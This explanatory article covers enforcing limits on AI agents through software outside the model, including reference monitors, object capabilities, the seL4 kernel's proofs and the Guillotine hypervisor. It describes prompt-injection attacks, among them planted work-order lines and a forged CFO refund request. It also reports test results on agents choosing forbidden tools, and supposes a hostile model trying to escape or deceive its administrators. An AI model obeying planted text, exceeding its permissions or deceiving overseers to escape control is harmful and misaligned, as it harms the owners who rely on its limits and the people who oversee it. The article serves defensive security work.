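# Enforcing limits on AI agents outside the model: object capabilities and verified separation kernels

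## What it means to place a limit outside the model

An AI agent is a learned model, today nearly always a large language model, connected to software that carries out the actions the model requests. Agents write code, answer customers, manage cloud servers and make payments. Whoever deploys one will want to limit which files it may open, how much money it may spend, and where a machine under its control may go. Developers can put such limits inside the model, through training or written instructions. They can also put them outside, in ordinary software that sits between the model and everything else and that the model's output cannot rewrite.

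The outside approach is much older than language models and rests on some fifty years of work in computer security. The two most relevant families of design from that work are object-capability systems, which give each program a few narrow, unforgeable permissions, and separation kernels, which are small operating-system cores that divide one machine into compartments. More recently, researchers have added verified gates, which check each request from a model before it reaches a tool.

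### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer supplies a list of tools, which are software operations such as sending mail or making a payment, each with a description and the form its inputs must take. The model reads that list together with the user's request and emits a structured block of text that names a tool and its arguments. A program parses the block, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model emits a final answer or the program stops it. Most tools run on the developer's side, but a few, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers.

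Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a survey of about 177,000 such tools. The share that change something outside the agent, rather than only read, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

The program that executes a call needs a credential: a password, an access token or a logged-in browser session. The bank or file system checks the credential, not the model, so the credential determines how much damage a bad request can do, much more than the model's skill does. Credentials often grant broad access. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI and concluded that by default they run whatever the model outputs with the full authority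 of the user who started them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types inside the user's own browser.

A hypothetical maintenance agent at an industrial site reads work orders, pays suppliers and drives an inspection vehicle. Its owner limits payments to 5,000 euros a day and requires the vehicle to stay inside the site's fence. The vehicle's motor controller is an actuator, a device that turns a command into physical motion. Research systems are close to this example. *ConfGuard* (2026) presents a checker that rejects values requested by predictive-maintenance agents when those values do not fit a calibrated physical model of the equipment.

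### Why an instruction is not a hard limit

The owner could write both rules into the agent's prompt, and on most days that would probably work, but the prompt, the work orders and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model as text in one stream. If a work order contains a line saying that the owner has lifted the payment limit, the model may act on it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Fortune (2025) describes a web version in which commands invisible to a human reader lead an agent to share a user's emails or empty a bank account.

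As countermeasures, developers mark which text is data, run detectors for suspicious passages, and train models to rank some instructions above others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that all of these impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that inherently has none. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's author as writing that "there is only ever 'next token'". OpenAI, which has little reason to exaggerate the problem, wrote about its own browser agent that month and called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

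Better training would not fully solve the problem, because the model lacks some of the information it needs. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) argues that a model cannot verify a claim of authority from the content of a message alone. A forged note from the owner can match a real one word for word, but software can tell them apart by checking a cryptographic signature.

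*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often written rules fail, using 200 tasks designed to draw a model towards a tool outside its role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to issue a 5,000-dollar refund. With no guidance, the three models tested chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, the rate fell to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a separate program removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, and checked again at the moment of the call, the rate was zero.

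That zero follows from the design and is hardly a measurement. The other percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because the models tested are small or old by current standards, Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt, and the main test required each model to pick a tool. In a further run, the models could decline, and Uppala gave them requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With the prompt alone, Haiku made no call in 99% of these cases and Llama in only 13%. The variation between models is more informative, because under identical instructions their violation rates differed ninefold, and Uppala found no link with general capability that would let a deployer predict them.

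Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives a more general reason for moving the limit in *Agent Safety is a Box*. People use agents because agents find ways around obstacles that nobody planned for, and a rule that narrows what the model will consider interferes with that ability. Brooker therefore wants a deterministic layer of control around the agent, such as a policy that permits a customer-service agent's refund only if the amount is under 500, a comparison that no prompt can change. Amazon, Brooker's employer, sells such a layer. The maintenance agent's daily cap is a little harder to enforce, because the checker has to keep a running total as well as look at each request.

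An outside check can still leave an agent free to do harm within its limits. In the experiments in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, an external checker rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records and removed no file outside the permitted scope in 1,350 trials. But in 31 of 42 trials of another kind, planted text induced the agent to delete files within its scope. Similarly, a gate could hold the maintenance agent's spending to 5,000 euros a day, and the money could still go to the wrong supplier.

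### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The standard test for a checker of this sort comes from a study for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some legitimate user would write and run a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed that a reference monitor check every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what that program may do. The checking mechanism must meet three requirements.

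- It must be tamper-proof, because a checker that the hostile program can alter checks nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

Anderson gave a commercial mainframe of the time as an example of failure. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory area, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended when it worked on a user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Anderson also noted that the concept assumes somebody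 has authenticated the users, guarded the building, protected the communication lines and supplied working hardware.

Li and colleagues applied the same three requirements to defences for agents. Rules in the system prompt met none of them. Methods that train a model to separate instructions from data partly met the requirement to be always invoked and failed the other two. Checks that intercept tool calls outside the model could be both tamper-proof and always invoked. However, the coding agents in the study checked file paths in some tools but not others, so an action refused by one tool could go through another. A check outside the model works only if every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through it, an assumption known as effect exclusivity.

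The check also has to come before the effect. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor placed where an agent's machine exchanges data with the outside. It distinguishes changes to stored state, which a monitor can hold in a staging area, from effects on other parties, which are irreversible once sent. A draft entry in the site's ledger is a change to stored state, and a bank transfer is an effect on another party. *Kairos* also acknowledges that whether an effect is authorised often depends on intentions nobody can write down in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block an action will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

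The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a limit to hold. John Rushby, a computer scientist then at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, used the term for an operating-system kernel together with the privileged programs that may override its rules. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), he insisted that a proof has to cover both. For the payment limit, the trusted computing base includes the gate, the code that keeps the daily total, the store that holds the bank credential, the operating system and the processor. For the fence, it also includes whatever supplies the vehicle's position to the checker. Neither includes the language model, which is the main attraction of putting the limit outside it. People have proved useful properties of a few thousand lines of conventional code, but nobody can yet prove much about a large neural network.

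### Access lists and capabilities

A checker needs a record of who may do what. Computer scientists usually draw it as an access matrix, with programs in the rows and resources in the columns. For the maintenance site, the matrix might look like this.

| | Work orders | Supplier account | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent | read | pay | drive |
| Accounts program | read | pay, view balance | none |
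| Site safety program | none | none | stop |

An access-control list stores one column with the resource it concerns. The vehicle's list allows the maintenance agent to drive it and the safety program to stop it. A capability system stores each row with the program it concerns, as a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits specified uses of it. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) compares it to a ticket, which proves that whoever presents it is authorised.

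Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access lists and capabilities differ as soon as rights start to change. Textbooks have often treated the two as equivalent because both record the same table, but the table shows rights only at a single moment. Suppose the maintenance agent starts a helper program to summarise one long work order. An access list has to identify programs by name, and naming thousands of short-lived programs is impractical, so real systems use a small number of accounts. The helper runs under the agent's account and receives every right in the agent's row, including payments and driving. In a capability system, the agent can give the helper only permission to read that one document. Any text planted in the document then reaches a program that cannot pay anyone, although the helper's summary may still carry the text back to the agent.

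Miller and colleagues call the helper's position in the first system ambient authority. The program uses the permissions of the account it runs under without selecting them, whether or not the task needs them. They picture a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix files work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, without choosing a credential to present, and the request succeeds or fails. The coding agents that Li and colleagues examined work the same way. Ambient authority also makes it easy to turn an agent into a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use authority they lack themselves.

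### The separation kernel

Capabilities limit what a program can refer to, but a lower layer has to keep programs separate. Rushby objected that the security kernels of the day imposed a single policy on the whole system, so ordinary functions such as printing needed special privileges to bypass it. He asked designers to imagine each component running on its own machine, with wires only where the designer had specified them. A separation kernel reproduces that arrangement on one processor and enforces no other policy. To a component, its compartment is indistinguishable from a separate machine, and information passes between compartments only along the configured channels.

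The definition is precise enough to use in proofs. In a system with two compartments, red and black, each has an imaginary private machine. When the real machine is in state *X*, red's private machine is in state *R*(*X*) and black's is in state *B*(*X*). When the processor carries out an operation for red, the real machine moves from some state *X* to a state *Y*. Rushby requires *R*(*Y*) to be the state red's private machine would have reached from *R*(*X*) by its own version of the operation, and *B*(*Y*) to equal *B*(*X*), so that nothing changes for black. Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation. These conditions require total isolation, but useful systems need some channels. Rushby proposed "cutting" each permitted channel on paper, by giving the two sides separate copies of the memory they share, and then proving isolation, which would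 show that there were no other channels.

An early kernel of this kind, built at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England, occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including data. Its builders kept it small by fixing the number of compartments, letting each program run until it voluntarily gave up the processor, and not allowing devices to write to memory directly.

On such a kernel, the maintenance agent's software would run in one compartment, a payment checker holding the bank credential in a second, and a fence checker wired to the motor controller in a third. The kernel ensures that the agent can reach the bank or the motors only through a checker. The 5,000-euro figure and the fence coordinates are in the checkers, not the kernel, and somebody still has to write the checkers correctly. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, made this division explicit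 with a three-layer structure, with the separation mechanism at the bottom.

Specialists disagree about where in this stack the effort should go. Some would start at the bottom and verify the kernel, as the seL4 project did for a working kernel. Others would give agents only narrow authority, so that an agent under an attacker's influence has little to misuse. A newer group would verify the code that controls access to tools. *Agenra* (2026), for instance, passes every tool call through a small core whose functions carry machine-checked proofs, though it cannot enforce a rule that the application's author left out of the policy. Still others expect all of these approaches to fail, because the proofs rest on assumptions about hardware, people and the physical world that a capable agent, or somebody steering one, may find a way to break.

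## The case for a proved kernel beneath the agent

Every checker that limits an agent is a program that depends on the operating system's kernel, the code that runs with full control over the processor and memory. Software that takes over the kernel can read the checker's credentials, reset its running totals or bypass it. The developers of seL4, a small kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, therefore want to secure the kernel first. One of them, Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, argues in *seL4* (2026) that a computer system can only be as reliable as its operating system. In his rough count, mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, and engineers expect one to three bugs per thousand lines. Even if code has improved since that estimate, thousands of faults remain, and a public vulnerability list shows about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

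On his blog, microkerneldude, Heiser adds that software faults differ from mechanical ones. Safety engineers treat mechanical failures as random, rare and independent, so the chance of several at once is tiny. But an attacker who knows of a software fault can trigger it at will and combine it with another. Heiser wants designers to assume that the attacker is already running code on the device, and to isolate that code from the few parts that matter. That assumption suits an agent that reads work orders written by strangers. The kernel enforces the same limits whether the model has been tricked or has aims of its own.

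A microkernel gives attackers less kernel code to exploit because it contains only what cannot work outside the kernel. Device drivers, file systems and network code run as ordinary programs. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Heiser does not consider small size sufficient, citing critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels (QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx), but small size does make a proof feasible. Proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If specifications grow in proportion to code, a kernel a thousand times larger than seL4 would take about a million times the work. Splitting it into modules would at best divide that work by the number of modules. In 1972, Anderson called for a checking mechanism small enough to analyse completely, and according to Heiser only a kernel of roughly seL4's size qualifies.

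### How seL4 distributes authority

seL4 provides threads, separate address spaces, messages between programs, control of processor time, delivery of signals from devices, and very little else. It represents each thread, message channel and piece of memory as an object. A program can act on an object only through a capability for it. Without a capability for another program's thread, for instance, a program can neither stop that thread nor read its registers.

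The kernel keeps each program's capabilities in internal tables, and the program refers to a capability by its position in them. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues point out in a 2013 paper, also titled *seL4*, that a program can make up a position but not a capability. If it guesses an empty position, the kernel rejects the call.

Memory works the same way. At start-up the kernel keeps enough for its own fixed data and a stack of limited size, and gives one program, the initial task, capabilities for the rest. This memory is "untyped", and no program can use it until one that holds its capability retypes it, turning a region into an object of a chosen kind. A region can become a thread, a message channel, a table of capabilities or a page table, which determines what memory a program can access. It can also become a frame, the only kind of object that holds a program's own data.

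The holder can derive other capabilities from the resulting one, with the same rights or fewer, and give them to other programs. For example, a derived capability might allow only reading a frame. The holder can also revoke what it has given. A single call to revoke the capability for an untyped region deletes every capability that descends from it, which destroys everything built in that region.

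On the maintenance site's computer, the initial task could build four compartments in this way. The agent's compartment would probably contain a complete Linux system in a virtual machine, because agent software is written to run on one. The payment and vehicle services would each be a small program in its own compartment. The model runs in its provider's data centre, so the agent needs a network connection, but an open connection would let it bypass the checkers. A fourth compartment would therefore hold the network card and forward the agent's traffic only to the provider and the work-order server.

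| Compartment | Channels to | Devices and data it alone holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | payment, vehicle and network services | none |
| Payment service | agent, network service | bank credential, day's running total |
| Vehicle service | agent | motor controller, position sensor |
| Network service | agent, payment service | network card, list of permitted destinations |

After creating the compartments and channels, the initial task destroys itself. No remaining program has enough authority to add a channel.

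Suppose a planted line in a work order has given an attacker full control of the agent's compartment, including administrator rights in its Linux system. The attacker wants the bank credential, but only the payment service holds capabilities for the memory frames that store it. The agent's compartment can create new page tables from its own untyped memory, but it can't map those frames into them without a capability. It can request one from the payment service, but a capability can pass only through a channel that carries the Grant right, which the configuration withholds between compartments. The motor controller responds to writes at certain memory addresses, which only the vehicle service can access. If the attacker asks the kernel for thousands of new objects, they use up only the agent's own memory.

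The attacker can still send payment requests, driving requests and network traffic to the services, so the limits now depend on a few small programs. Heiser reports that most components of LionsOS, an operating system the UNSW group is building on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines of code. In early trials, automated tools could verify such components one at a time, because seL4 guarantees that nothing reaches them except through their interfaces.

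Heiser also says that seL4 is not prone to confused-deputy attacks because programs have no ambient authority. That holds for the kernel's own objects. But the payment service uses its own credential on the agent's behalf, so it is still a deputy, and only its code can check whether a request should be allowed.

### What the theorems establish

The table above is only a plan, and an error in the kernel could defeat it. The proofs connect the plan to the code that runs. The team wrote them in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof with a small program.

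The central theorem is functional correctness, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved for the kernel's C code. The proof compares two descriptions of the kernel. One, *A*, is an abstract specification of what each call should do, and the other, *C*, is a formal model of the C program. For any starting state *s* and any sequence of actions *q*, let execution(*A*, *s*, *q*) be the set of states that *A* can reach. The theorem is that for every *s* and every *q*,

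execution(*C*, *s*, *q*) ⊆ execution(*A*, *s*, *q*).

The code therefore does only what the specification allows. It never crashes, overflows its stack or reads past the end of an array, because the specification includes none of these behaviours. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team completed the proof on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for an unproved step.

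A functionally correct kernel would offer little protection if its specification let any program read any memory. The next proofs therefore concern the specification, and refer to a policy *P* that lists the compartments and what each may do to the others. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) deals with changes to data. It proves that two things follow if *P* correctly bounds every compartment's authority in state *s* and the machine moves from *s* to *s*′ while compartment *c* is running.

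- *P* still bounds every compartment's authority in *s*′ (authority confinement).
- *P* allows *c* to make every change between *s* and *s*′ (integrity).

Authority confinement means the same argument applies again from *s*′, so both properties hold after any number of steps. While the agent's compartment runs, it can put a message in its channel to the payment service but cannot change the service's running total.

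Availability is the guarantee that one application cannot interfere with another's access to resources, according to Ryan Barry in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Barry works at Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work. For memory, the guarantee follows from the untyped design. A program must supply the memory for any new kernel object it requests, so it cannot exhaust the kernel's memory or another program's. For processor time, the kernel can give each compartment a fixed turn. A newer configuration also gives each task a budget, such as 2 microseconds in every 10. The vehicle service needs this protection most, because a late fence check may come after the vehicle has left the site.

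Confidentiality is harder to define. Murray and colleagues proved a form of noninterference, the property that one compartment's secrets make no difference to what another can observe. They compare two imaginary runs of the machine, one starting in state *s* and the other in state *t*. Choose a compartment *p* and a number of steps *n*, and let sources(*n*, *s*, *p*) be *p* itself together with every compartment that may pass information to *p* within *n* steps, directly or through others. The two starting states agree on the scheduler's data and on everything that the compartments in this set can read. They may differ in every other respect. The theorem is that after *n* steps, when the runs have reached *s*′ and *t*′, everything *p* can read is still identical:

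if *s* and *t* agree on sources(*n*, *s*, *p*), then *s*′ and *t*′ agree on *p*.

If the same computer also had a payroll compartment with no channel to any of the others, someone could change every salary in it without affecting any data in the agent's compartment, however long the machine ran and whatever the agent tried. The bank credential has weaker protection. The payment service has to answer the agent, so it is one of the agent's sources, and the theorem doesn't rule out a reply that contains the credential. The kernel ensures that secrets can leave only through the configured channels, but the programs at the ends of those channels have to keep secrets from being sent through them.

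Rushby proposed a proof of isolation in 1981. Murray and colleagues completed one for the C code of a working kernel, seL4, and found leaks that surprised even people who had worked on it for years. For example, the kernel destroys an object when the last capability for it is deleted, so the effect of deleting a capability depended on whether another compartment still held one. This gave the two compartments a way to signal. The team fixed this by requiring an extra copy of every capability that crosses between compartments, stored where no program can delete it.

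With this fix, the confidentiality theorem applies only while the channels between compartments stay as they were at start-up. An owner might want to keep a supervisor program running that can revoke the agent's whole compartment in an emergency, but doing so would remove channels, and the theorem would no longer apply. The owner could instead have the payment and vehicle services refuse all further requests, which leaves the channels in place.

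A theorem about the specification must also hold for the code, and confidentiality theorems do not carry over automatically. If a specification allows a call to return either 0 or 1, a program that returns one bit of a secret key satisfies it. Murray and colleagues spent about 23 person-months removing such choices from the specification wherever a user program could see the result. After that, functional correctness was enough to extend the theorem to the C code.

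The remaining gap is between the C code and the instructions that the processor executes. The team compiles the C code with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably many bugs. Instead of verifying GCC, the team checks its output by translation validation, which Heiser describes in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. An automatic tool converts both the C code and the compiled binary into a common intermediate form, and solvers then prove the two equivalent, one short stretch of code at a time. This extends the chain of proofs from the specification to the binary, so the trusted computing base no longer includes the compiler.

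This last step has so far been done only for 32-bit Arm (Armv7) and 64-bit RISC-V, according to *The seL4 verification project* by UNSW's Trustworthy Systems group. On 64-bit Arm, the owner of the maintenance site would still have to trust the compiler. That risk is real, since the seL4 Foundation's release notes, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026), record a fix for a miscompilation with GCC 14.2 that affected a call programs make to the kernel.

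### The effort, and the state of the proofs in 2026

Heiser puts the first proof of functional correctness at 11 person-years, not counting the reusable tools the team built during the project. Murray and colleagues give about 25 person-years, and the tools probably explain much of the difference. The proof had 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. The later theorems took less work because the team could prove them about the simpler specification. The integrity proof took about 10 person-months and the confidentiality proof about 51. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines in total, because every new feature and processor needs its own.

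These proofs can take years. For the 64-bit Arm architecture, Proofcraft finished proving functional correctness in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality on 21 August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026). The security proofs were difficult mainly because they had to cover new kinds of state. To run a Linux system in a virtual machine, as the agent's compartment would, the kernel loads a virtual processor's contents into physical registers, and those contents can remain there when another compartment runs. Barry says the team needed new proof techniques to handle this.

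Two other advances in 2026 are relevant to the maintenance site. In June, Proofcraft finished the functional-correctness proof for the version of seL4 that enforces time budgets. The proof so far covers only RISC-V, and Proofcraft will now port it to 64-bit Arm. That month it also relaxed a condition in the confidentiality proof that had required developers to fix each compartment's share of processor time for the life of the system. A system can now switch between several prepared schedules, for instance giving compartments long turns while the virtual machines start and shorter ones afterwards. The proofs still cover only one processor core per kernel.

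Heiser's claim that only a very small kernel can be proved depends on the cost of human labour, which may be changing. Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist at Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, told the 2026 seL4 summit that AI is rapidly making formal verification easier. If AI takes over most of the proof writing, larger kernels could be proved and seL4's small size would matter less, but the case for having a proof would stay the same.

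### Why a more capable model does not weaken the proof

Most defences for agents get weaker as attackers get better. A filter for malicious text stops the attacks its developers thought of, and testers can try only some of the possible sequences of system calls. A more capable model, or a person using one, will find sequences the testers missed.

The seL4 theorems cover every sequence of actions an attacker could take. Murray and colleagues assume that once the system has started, all software outside the kernel is malicious and the different programs cooperate. The attacker may run any instructions, make any kernel call, and know the code and configuration of the whole system. A more intelligent attacker may choose a better sequence, but the theorems already cover it. The owner of the maintenance site can therefore replace the model with a much more powerful one and keep the proof unchanged,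 but would have to measure again how reliably each new model follows a written instruction.

By 2026, AI tools had become good at finding serious flaws in software, and Anthropic reported a number of flaws in seL4. According to the seL4 Foundation, version 17.0.0, which fixed them, dealt with flaws in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs do not cover. The previous release fixed flaws of the same kinds, but some of those also affected verified configurations because they were in low-level routines that the proofs assume to be correct. None of the reports contradicted a theorem, but they suggest that a capable attacker would concentrate on the assumptions about hardware, timing and unverified code.

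The proof does not stop a more capable agent from doing more harm within its limits, for instance with a more convincing false invoice.

### Guillotine, a hypervisor for hostile models

seL4's designers had no particular kind of program in mind. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose a system specifically for AI models that might try to escape. Guillotine is a hypervisor, a layer of software and hardware that runs other software under supervision. It would enclose the model itself, in the data centre that runs it, whereas the compartments described above enclose the software that acts on the model's output. The maintenance site rents its model, so the provider would have to install Guillotine.

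The design Mickens and colleagues propose starts with the chip. It puts the supervisor and the model on separate cores with separate memory, because on an ordinary processor they would share caches and other internal circuits, and traces left there can reveal what the supervisor is doing. The model's cores have no physical connection to the supervisor's memory, but the supervisor can pause a model core, read its contents, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off. The supervisor also prevents the model from creating or altering executable code, so the model cannot rewrite the program that runs it.

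The model reaches everything else, including graphics processors and the network, through "ports", each of which is a capability for one device. To use a port, the model writes a request into shared memory and signals a supervisor core, which examines the request and operates the device itself. The supervisor's software includes a misbehaviour detector that looks for signs of danger in the model's inputs, outputs and internal state. The system moves between six levels of isolation depending on the detector's findings or a decision by human administrators.

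1. In standard operation, the model uses its ports under supervision.
2. On probation, the supervisor restricts the ports or records more of what passes through them.
3. When severed, the model has no ports, but its cores stay on so that investigators can examine them.
4. Offline, all cores lose power and switches disconnect the cables.
5. "Decapitation" damages the cables, so that somebody has to replace them by hand.
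6. "Immolation" destroys the machines, for example by fire or flooding.

Seven people administer the system. Three of them can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to relax it, because Mickens and colleagues expect a hostile model to try to persuade or deceive the administrators. If the administrators' console and the supervisor lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

Guillotine mainly adds separate hardware and physical means of shutdown to a proved kernel. Separate cores remove many of the timing leaks that the seL4 theorems don't cover, and cutting a cable still works if every layer of software has failed. But the trusted computing base grows to include the new chips and the misbehaviour detector, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box and leave to others to design. Nobody can prove that a detector recognises every dangerous plan, so the detector, unlike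 a proved kernel, could get weaker as models improve.

The two designs also treat secrecy differently. Mickens and colleagues want to stop the model from learning how its enclosure works, while Murray and colleagues assume that the attacker has read all the code. The seL4 assumption looks safer for a model that may have read the published design during training. Mickens and colleagues do call for formal verification of Guillotine's software, and they cite seL4 as evidence that this is possible. So far Guillotine is only a proposal, published at an operating systems workshop, and its designers report no chip, working hypervisor or measurements of the supervision's overhead.

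## The case for object capabilities

A kernel can keep the agent, the payment service and the motor controller apart, but it doesn't control what the agent does with the resources it is allowed to use. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private file and then sends a request to the company hosting its model. The agent needs both permissions for its work, so a sandbox allows both steps. If the request contains the file's text, the secret leaks without the agent breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

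Isolation is also coarse. The kernel cannot distinguish a helper that summarises a work order from a program that pays an invoice if both run in the agent's compartment.

Advocates of object capabilities conclude that authority should come only from holding references. An object capability is an ordinary reference to an object in a programming language or operating system, with no separate list of permissions. The same rule can therefore apply to every helper and every object inside a compartment.

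### From a lost billing file to a design principle

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, trace the model to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who in 1966 described an operating system in which unforgeable capabilities control access to resources. seL4's kernel-held capabilities are related to this model. For years many programmers found the idea elegant but didn't see why they needed it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy says he was one of them until an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

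Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory. The operators therefore gave the compiler a licence to write any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

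Hardy finds that none of the obvious repairs works. The compiler could refuse names in the system directory, but some users had legitimate access to files there. It could instead refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and each new one would mean changing the compiler again. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only resource to protect. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

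Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its user and its licence, and no way to indicate which one it meant to use for each file. With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot supply one, and typing the file's name has no effect. Hardy had a commercial interest in this answer because his company, Key Logic, built a capability operating system called KeyKOS, but his diagnosis does not depend on the product.

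Miller and Shapiro show the same difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names. It must be able to open any file the user might name, so it needs all of the user's authority over files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and gives the program the open connections, which are all the authority it needs. Most tools for AI agents take names, as `cp` does.

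An agent that reads work orders is a deputy like the compiler. It acts with the site owner's authority but takes some of its instructions from whoever wrote the order. If someone writes an order requesting the site's bank statements as an attachment, an agent whose tools accept file names can attach them. In a capability design, the work-order system would send each order with references to the documents it concerns, and a file name in the text would not give the agent access to the file.

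This helps less if the agent holds many references at once. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can still become a confused deputy if it tries every reference it holds to see which one works. A language model that chooses among its references after reading a stranger's text runs much the same risk. The owner would do better to start a new helper for each order and give it only the references that order needs. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later developed the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks for programming languages in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They also proved that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

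In his Johns Hopkins University dissertation, *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) extended the approach to components that run at the same time on different machines, where both the components and the machines may be malicious. He presented E, a programming language for this purpose, and a virus-resistant desktop written in E.

### How a program comes to hold a reference

Miller lists four ways in which one object can come to hold a reference to another.

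- By initial conditions, the reference exists when the system starts. The owner of the maintenance site sets up the first objects and connects them.
- By parenthood, an object that creates another receives the only reference to it.
- By endowment, the creator gives the new object some of its own references at the moment of creation.
- By introduction, an object that holds references to two others sends one of them a reference to the other.

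Miller and Shapiro summarise the consequence as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose no reference connects a group of objects to the rest of the system in either direction. Creating objects inside the group only makes the group larger. An introduction needs an object that already has references to both parties, and no object has references both inside and outside the group. The group therefore stays isolated, however many steps the system takes. An engineer can tell whether a connection is possible by following arrows on a diagram, whereas other sets of rules can make this question undecidable.

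The argument holds only if objects have no other way to affect one another. A suitable language must therefore rule out forged pointers, access to another object's private data, and shared variables that any object can change. C++ fails because a program can turn a number into a pointer, and Java and Smalltalk fail because of their shared variables.

Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which is every effect it can cause, including through other programs. A helper that can only send summaries to the maintenance agent has no permission to pay anyone, but it has the authority to pay if the agent pays whatever bill a summary mentions. The diagram of references still sets an upper bound on authority, because a helper with no path to the bank can't cause a payment. Where a path exists, whether the helper can cause a payment depends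 on how the programs along the path behave, which the diagram doesn't show. A language model's behavior is hard to predict, so the useful restrictions are in the ordinary objects between the model and the bank.

A language model produces text and cannot hold a reference. The program that runs the model has to keep a table of references and let the model choose one by its label, as a program on seL4 identifies a capability by its position in a table. Alternatively, the model can write code in a language that enforces the object-capability rules.

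### Weaker references, forwarders and membranes

Attenuating a capability means deriving a weaker one from it. In an object-capability system, a programmer does this in ordinary code by writing a small object that holds the strong reference and offers only some of its operations, then giving out a reference to the small object instead. If the full supplier account allows payments and shows the balance, a read-only version only shows the balance. Whoever receives the weaker reference can weaken it again for somebody else without asking an administrator. The restriction can be any rule a programmer can write, such as allowing payments to one named supplier on weekdays only.

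A read-only reference to a folder may still return full references to the files inside it. EROS, a redesign of KeyKOS, prevents this with "weak" capabilities, as Heiser (2002) describes in his lecture notes. Any capability that a program obtains through a weak one is also read-only and weak, so the restriction applies at every depth.

Miller and colleagues show how to withdraw the access that a capability gives. Critics have often said that nobody can take a capability back, and Miller and colleagues agree that this is true of the reference itself. In their example, a program called Alice wants to let another program, Bob, use a resource called Carol for a limited time.

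1. Alice creates two linked objects, a forwarder F and a switch R, and connects R to Carol.
2. She gives Bob a reference to F and keeps R for herself.
3. Every message that Bob sends to F passes through R to Carol, so Bob can use F as if it were Carol.
4. When Alice wants to end the arrangement, she tells R to drop its reference to Carol. Bob still has F, which no longer does anything.

If Bob has meanwhile passed F to a third program, that program loses access at the same moment. David Redell described this method in 1974. The method cannot take back anything Bob has already read, and each forwarder adds a step to every message. KeyKOS and EROS reduce that overhead by storing where a chain of forwarders leads. Heiser noted in 2002 that there were no data on the overhead of the indirection when EROS used it to enforce a system-wide policy.

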